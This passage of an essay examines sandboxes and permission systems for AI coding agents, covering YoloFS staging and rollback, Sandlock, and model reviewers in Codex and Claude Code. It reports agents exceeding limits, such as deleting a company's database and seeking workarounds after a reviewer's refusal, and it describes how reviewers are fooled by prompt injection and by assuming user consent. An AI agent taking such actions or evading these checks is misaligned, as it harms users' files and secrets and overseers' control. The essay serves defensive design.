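| Flatpak | A folder the user picks | A path in the portal's directory | The user withdraws the grant |

Capsicum, Fuchsia and WASI, like today's coding agents, can limit a program to particular directories, but they enforce the limit differently. The program holds a reference to each directory it may use and can look up files only relative to those references. The path to a developer's tax return outside those directories doesn't resolve to any file, so the system doesn't need a list of forbidden paths.

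Macs are closer to ordinary computers because apps still use paths in the shared tree, and the system checks each app's grants when the app opens a file.

References also make it easier to give different programs different access. A diagram by Watson and colleagues shows a web server with two worker processes, each holding a reference to a different website's directory. The web shop's developer could similarly let the formatter change `server/src`, and let the test runner read all of `server` but write only to a temporary directory. The tests could not then rewrite themselves or delete the documentation, both of which today's agent sandboxes allow.

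### Compilers and shells expect to open any path

The main obstacle to using these systems for programming is that compilers, shells and build tools find files by trying paths. When an agent runs `npm test`, the shell searches a list of directories for a program called `npm`, which then looks for settings in the project and in the home directory. Node, the program that runs the shop's JavaScript, finds an installed component by looking for a folder called `node_modules` next to the file that needs it, then in the parent directory, and so on up the tree. Git searches upwards for `.git` in the same way, and a compiler tries one library directory after another.

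These programs build file paths as they run and expect some attempts to open them to fail. Nobody can open all the files in advance, because nobody has a complete list of the ones the programs will need.

Rewriting the tools would be a huge job. Even starting another program is difficult in Capsicum, because a program file usually contains the path of a second program that has to load it. Watson and colleagues had to write a new loader and pass it the library directories as capabilities. They found that running a program and tracing what fails is often the best way to discover what it needs. This works for `tcpdump`, which does much the same thing every time, but a compiler needs different files for each project. WASI's standard interface for command-line programs currently has no way to start another program, so a build tool that starts a compiler would need a redesign or some extension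 to the standard.

Another approach is to let the shell open the files. Watson and colleagues discuss Plash, a shell by Mark Seaborn that keeps the user's full access but puts each command in a sandbox. The harness could do the same for an agent's commands. If the agent asked to compress `report.txt`, the harness could open that file and pass it to `gzip`. But `npm test` doesn't name any files, so the harness would have nothing to open.

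The most practical remedy is to give the tools a directory tree that contains only what they may use, as Starnix does. Linux can already do this. Bubblewrap, which Claude Code and Codex use, starts with an empty tree and adds the directories its caller lists. Flatpak also uses Bubblewrap, and by default adds a set of system libraries, the app's own files and some private storage. The coding agents instead add nearly the whole disk as read-only.

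For the web shop, a smaller tree could hold `server`, Node, the system libraries and the package cache. The tools could still search it by path, and it wouldn't contain the tax return. But someone would have to work out what each project needs, and a missing directory could break the build in a confusing way. The Flatpak version of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, requests access to the user's files across the whole computer at installation, presumably because developers expect their tools to find everything.

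## Can access be granted as the task needs it?

Limiting a file tree to what a project needs requires someone to list the necessary files before the agent starts, when nobody yet knows what the work will require. It would be easier to start with a few files and decide whether to allow access to each additional one when a program first tries to open it. Today's sandboxes can't do this because they can't pause a command to request approval.

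YoloFS, the experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues, can pause a file access request while the user decides whether to allow it. It also stages the agent's changes, keeping them separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so most changes need no decision until the session ends. It runs on Linux and works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI. When the agent runs a command, the harness starts it with YoloFS as its file tree. The command and every program it starts still find files at their usual paths, so a compiler can search for its libraries, but every access goes through YoloFS.

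### Keeping changes away from the real files

Linux already includes OverlayFS, which can stage changes by laying a second directory tree over the real one and putting every changed file in the second tree. It handles renaming badly because it first copies the whole file into the second tree, even if the file is a large video whose contents haven't changed.

YoloFS avoids that copy by storing contents and names separately. It puts the contents of new and changed files in one flat directory, with numbers as file names. An in-memory structure called the override tree records what each affected path now refers to, which can be a numbered file, a place in the real file system, or nothing. YoloFS also appends each change in the override tree to a journal on disk.

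Suppose the agent in `server` rewrites the cart code, deletes an old document and renames the test directory:

| Journal record | New entries in the override tree | Effect on the real files if the user commits |
|---|---|---|
| Stage `src/cart.js` as file 1 | `src/cart.js` stands for file 1 | File 1 replaces the old cart code |
| Delete `docs/old.md` | `docs/old.md` stands for nothing | The document disappears |
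| Rename `test` to `tests` | `tests` stands for the real `test` directory, and `test` for nothing | The directory gets its new name |

When a program opens a file, YoloFS checks the override tree and uses the real file if it finds no entry there. The test runner therefore reads the new cart code, while the developer's editor, which runs outside YoloFS, still shows the old version. Editing a large file takes more work than renaming it, since YoloFS has to copy a real file before the agent can change part of it.

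At the end of the session, a command-line program replays the journal and shows the developer the net result. The developer can commit the changes, drop them, or leave them staged for later. The agent can't commit changes because the kernel rejects commit requests from any program running inside YoloFS.

Staging covers most of what git doesn't: uncommitted work, ignored files, the `.git` folder and files outside the project.

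### Going back to before a command

With staging alone, an agent that noticed a bad command would have to discard the whole session to undo it. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after every command by writing a marker in the journal. The records between two markers are the changes that one command made. Each record also includes what the path referred to before the change, so YoloFS can work out a command's effects from those records alone.

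YoloFS also has to preserve old contents. Each marker raises a counter, and YoloFS labels every numbered file with the counter's value when it creates the file. If the agent edits `src/cart.js` again after a snapshot, the label on the existing numbered file is out of date, so YoloFS writes the new version to a new numbered file and keeps the old one.

To undo a command, the agent "travels" to an earlier marker. YoloFS rebuilds the override tree for that moment and adds a marker to record the trip, but deletes nothing. Suppose the agent runs a clean-up command that removes too much, and travels back. The clean-up's records stay in the journal, but YoloFS skips them when it works out the current state. If the clean-up turns out to have been right, the agent can travel forward again. At the end, the developer can see what the agent tried and abandoned.

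All this adds little overhead. When Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on a 1 GB staged file, it read and wrote within 2% of the speed of Ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath. They also replayed a real series of changes to the Linux kernel, with a build after each. YoloFS was about as fast as Ext4, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS on the same job, and in another test it could not handle more than about 50 snapshots.

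### Rules that change during the work

Undoing a change doesn't help if a program has read a secret, so YoloFS also controls access. Each path has one of five rules:

| Rule | Reading and running | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Yes | Yes |
| `write-ask` | Yes | Asks the user |
| `read-only` | Yes | No |
| `ask` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `deny` | No | No |

A path without its own rule takes the rule of the nearest directory above it that has one. A more specific rule can be looser or stricter, so the developer could set the home directory to `ask`, `server` to `allow` and `server/.git` to `read-only`.

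When a program tries to open a file under an `ask` rule, YoloFS pauses the part of the program that made the request and sends the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user agrees, the program carries on as though the file had been slow to open. If the user refuses or doesn't answer in time, the program gets an error. The user can answer for this one access or save a rule, which applies from the next access and in later sessions on the same project. The agent can't change the rules, and no rule gives it more access than the user's account has.

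This resembles a powerbox, except that the program picks the file and the user only approves the choice. The user therefore has to answer requests again, although "may this program read this file?" is a much better question than "may I run this build?"

### One build, followed through

Zhong and colleagues imagine a malicious component whose script targets the developer's login key and command-line settings during a build. The example shows how the parts work together.

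The build starts without an approval request. The key is in the home directory, where the default rule is `ask`, so YoloFS pauses the script and shows the developer which file the script is trying to read. The developer refuses and saves the answer as a `deny` rule. YoloFS records the refused access and the new rule in the journal.

The settings file is also in the home directory, so the attempt to change it should raise a second question. If the developer is distracted and allows it, the change goes into a numbered file and the real settings stay as they were, so the next terminal window the developer opens is safe.

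After the build, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent the refused access and the changed files. If the agent recognises the attack, it can roll back to the state before the build, choose another component and build again. The developer reviews the remaining changes before committing them.

The distracted answer did no harm because someone could still catch the change before the commit. If the developer had given the same answer about the key, the script would have read it, and restoring a snapshot would not have undone the disclosure. The developer would have had to replace the key.

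### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues used their 11 small projects, in which a routine command does hidden damage, to test whether an agent would recognise the damage.

The agents that ran without YoloFS could investigate but rarely did. Claude Code avoided the damage in only one project, where it decompiled a program called an optimizer and then asked the user. Copilot also succeeded only once, by reading the scripts behind a packaging command and then asking the user. Claude Code even ran all three of the plainly readable scripts.

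The researchers then ran Claude Code, with the same model, on YoloFS. After each command, Claude Code received a list of the files created, changed and deleted, and it could restore the files to an earlier state. The researchers did not tell it to look for damage.

| Where the damaging code was | Projects | Agent undid the damage | Agent accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
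| In a script started from a build file | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Behind three or more layers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In a compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agent corrected two cases at every level. With so few projects, that may be luck, but it is also what we would expect if the agent judged commands by their results, since it could notice a missing file even when the code was hidden. In one project, a code-checking command deleted two files. The agent wrote that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and went back.

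In the other three projects, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with standard ones, which the agent called "safe and expected for a dependency installation". A program that was supposed to repair configuration files reset them instead, and the agent read the results and approved them. YoloFS still held all these changes back for the user.

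YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts this as 11 out of 11 "caught". That is generous. Only the eight self-corrections are solid results, because no user took part in the experiment. A developer who sees a changed `.env` file after an installation may well reason as the agent did.

The projects were also tiny, so a deleted file stood out. A real build can create thousands of files, and the agent would have to notice one deletion among those changes. Since every command in the set was destructive, the experiment can't show how often an agent would undo a surprising but legitimate change.

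### Sandlock: a copy without special privileges

YoloFS is partly a kernel module, so installing it requires administrator rights. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that an ordinary user can run and that can also hold back changes to files.

Sandlock sets some rules before a command starts, such as which directories the command may read. The kernel enforces these on its own, using Landlock and seccomp. Other decisions depend on what the command does. For these, the kernel pauses the request and passes it to a supervisor, an ordinary program running alongside the command.

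Sandlock stages changes through the supervisor, which redirects the operation to a separate directory when the command tries to change, create, rename or delete a file. When the command reads a file or lists a directory, the supervisor combines the separate directory with the real one, so the results include the command's own changes. Afterwards, Sandlock can commit the changes, drop them, or keep them for inspection.

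The example in Sandlock's manual commits the changes if the command succeeds. This is a poor test, because a clean-up script could delete the source code and report success, and the deletion would be committed without review. The manual also describes a trial run that lists the changes and discards them, but the developer then has to run the command again for real, and it may behave differently. It is safer to keep the changes and inspect them before committing.

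Sandlock can also tighten its rules while a command runs. Installing components needs the network, for instance, but running the tests usually doesn't. The harness can supply a small function that Sandlock calls when one program starts another, and that function could cut off the network once the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to stop an attack, since a hostile program can use any name. The function is useful for detecting that the work has entered a new phase. YoloFS's questions mostly do the opposite, granting more access as the work goes on, and a good system would probably include both.

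Sandlock's measured overhead is low. On a six-core workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. Redis, a database program often used to measure speed, handled about 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it. The Redis test used only rules that the kernel enforces without the supervisor. When the supervisor had to handle network messages, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. But Wang and Zheng give no figure for redirected file changes, which also go through the supervisor, and a large build makes many of them.

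Sandlock can instead leave the copying to BranchFS, a separate file system, but that may not be faster. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, operations such as creating and renaming files were more than 20 times slower on BranchFS than on the other file systems, and BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build.

### Effects that can't wait for review

Neither system stages anything that leaves the computer. If the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been working in YoloFS, the file system would have recorded no change.

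Undoing only the file changes can make matters worse. Suppose the shop's agent runs a script that changes the structure of the test database, then restores the files to their state before the script ran. The code is again written for the old structure, but the database still has the new one.

Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user commits. That would work for a message that needs no reply, such as a notification to a colleague, but not for downloading a component that the agent needs for its next step. Most of an agent's network use is like the download, so the decision to allow a request has to come before it is sent, as it does for reading a secret.

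Staging also has a smaller problem when the changes reach the real files. A build file that was harmless in the staged copy can run with the developer's full rights after the commit. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a similar system that asks for approval only at the commit and singles out build scripts and version-control hooks, because other programs will act on them.

### A model in the user's place

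Increasingly, another model answers the permission questions that remain. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to check that an access is safe and needed for the task before the kernel carries it out. Across 340 attacks, this cut the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

Commercial products use models to review whole actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the option in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and a second agent decides whether to allow the first agent's requests to go beyond it. The second agent sees the conversation, the relevant tool results and the exact action, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. If it refuses, Codex tells the first agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50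 reviews, Codex stops that round of work.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals, the agent found another way to proceed, so a person had to step in three times instead of 720.

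The reviewer's 99% approval rate looks similar to that of the tired humans it replaces, so its usefulness depends on which actions it refuses. It stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of agents going too far and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues say testers still found ways to mislead it, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

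Claude Code has gone further and made its reviewing model the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

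The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers working on theirs may do better. Anthropic also has a product to promote. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue. These results are far better evidence of inattention than the high approval rates alone.

Anthropic also reports that users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. Many of those plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety. Still, people evidently read when the question is about the work as a whole, which is some reason to hope that they would read a list of staged changes.

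Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent's arguments and text in hostile files from swaying the reviewer, but it also means the reviewer can't check whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer sees more information, which also makes it easier to sway.

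When Anthropic's reviewer misses something, it has usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user consented. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the reviewer may take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. This mistake is hard to train away because people's requests are vague, and a reviewer that demanded explicit consent for everything would bring back all the questions.

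### Who gets the last word

| Design | What needs a decision | Who decides | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS, during a command | Access to a path marked `ask` | The user | The path, the operation and the program's name |
| YoloFS, at the end | Whether to keep the changes | The user, after the agent's own corrections | The changed files and refused accesses |
| Sandlock | Whether to keep the changes | Whoever sets up the command, often in advance | Whether the command succeeded, or a list of changes |
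| Codex with automatic review | Actions beyond the sandbox | A second model | The conversation, tool results and exact action |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | A second model | The user's messages and the agent's actions |

The reviewers in the last two rows differ in how they treat commands inside the project. OpenAI's reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox, so it never checks a command that deletes the project's source code. Claude Code's reviewer checks shell commands inside the project, and before a command that could discard uncommitted work runs, it checks whether there is any such work. Neither product reviews edits made with the file tools.

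Neither reviewer could be relied on to stop the malicious build. Each would see an ordinary build command that the developer had good reason to want, and the conversation would not include any mention of the script or the key. YoloFS does better here because it asks about the file when the script tries to open it.

In a company, administrators can overrule both the user and the model. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, they can fix who reviews approval requests and what policy the reviewing model follows. A Codex user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and can refuse if the policy bars users from overriding it. Claude Code's administrators can add actions that the reviewer must never approve, even if a user asks. Such rules suit prohibitions that hold for every task, such as a ban on publishing customer data, but they can't grant access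 as a task needs it, because an administrator can't know in advance that Tuesday's job needs a change to `common`.

### The rules are still about paths

YoloFS applies a path's rule to every program, which prevents the common trick of reading a forbidden file with a different command. But permission meant for one program also extends to all the others.

Suppose the shop uses private components, and the package manager fetches them with a password stored in its settings file in the home directory. YoloFS prompts the developer to decide whether the package manager may read that file. The developer agrees and saves the rule, since the installation can't work otherwise. The developer meant to approve one program, but the saved rule records only the path, so the install script of any component can now read the password without another prompt. This is still ambient authority, though limited to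 the files that someone has approved.

Saved rules also tend to end up covering whole directories. When the agent first opens a file in `common` to rename the order field, the developer can approve that file alone and be asked again about the next one. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* recommends saving the rule on a directory further up, so that the developer isn't asked about the next hundred accesses. Most people would do that, which gives the agent the same access as adding `common` to the workspace. The developer at least makes the decision when the need is clear, and any changes to `common` remain staged.

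The rule then stays in the project's configuration. The developer can remove it, but nothing prompts them to, and the next task may not need `common`. After a few months of saved answers, an agent repairing the discount test could have access to everything any earlier task needed. Rules that expired at the end of each session would prevent this, but the developer would have to answer the same questions again the next day.
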